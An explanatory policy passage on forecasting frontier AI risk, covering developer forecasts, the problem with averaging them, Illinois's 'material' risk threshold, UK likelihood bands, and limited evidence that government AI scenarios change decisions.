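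Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Regulators will fairly soon be able to compare these estimates with what happened.

The developers who signed the code have discussed combining these forecasts into a single view for the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast could be useful, but an average would be misleading. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of reaching a new level of risk within a year. The average is 20%, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company reaches that level is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A regulator who has to be ready for the first dangerous model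 needs this second probability. Because the companies use similar methods and chips, their chances are not independent, and the true figure is probably between 20% and 67%. The regulator should therefore ask for the separate forecasts as well as the average.

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material" and gives no number for likelihood, so each developer has to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is material. Two companies could give the same risk the same probability and disagree about whether the law applies to it.

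The UK government already estimates the likelihood of some national risks. The 2023 edition of its National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious risks to the country, sorted emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks into five bands of likelihood, ranging from below 0.2% to above 25%. It treated AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk and did not assign it to a band.

Bands like these are most useful for rare disasters, because they separate a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance. They would be less useful for choosing between the invented licensing policies, because the top band contains both 26% and 90%, which fall on opposite sides of the 30% break-even probability with a late trigger. A single score for AI as a whole wouldn't make sense, but the government could score a specific emergency, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power to a city. Officials could then compare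 it with the other risks they plan for.

### Has a scenario changed a decision?

There is good evidence that officials use AI scenarios. GO-Science says that its scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across the UK government have used them to test policies. Twelve departments and the AI Security Institute took part in workshops for the 2026 scenarios.

The evidence that scenarios change policy is much weaker. GO-Science's one detailed case study covers the health department's version of the set, which extended three of the scenarios further into the future to make them more extreme. The department examined how each would affect patients, staff, inequality, and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used their answers to refine the scenarios. The aim was to find actions that would make sense in several futures, but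 the case study doesn't report any action the department took or any plan it changed.

The clearest example is still the California water agency that decided to invest earlier in water efficiency after a scenario exercise. The agency had a written plan, so people could see what had changed. A government department working on AI may have changed its mind just as much without leaving a record. Confidential advice to ministers could also contain examples the public never sees.

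Sarma and colleagues think that senior officials will have to direct their staff to combine forecasts with planning, because this seldom happens otherwise. A senior official could also require a short record of each exercise, containing the draft policy before and after it and the scenario that led to each change. For the Illinois law, the record might list a lower revenue threshold because of Open Frontier and more frequent audits because of Take-Off. If most exercises led to no changes, the government should use different scenarios or stop holding the workshops.
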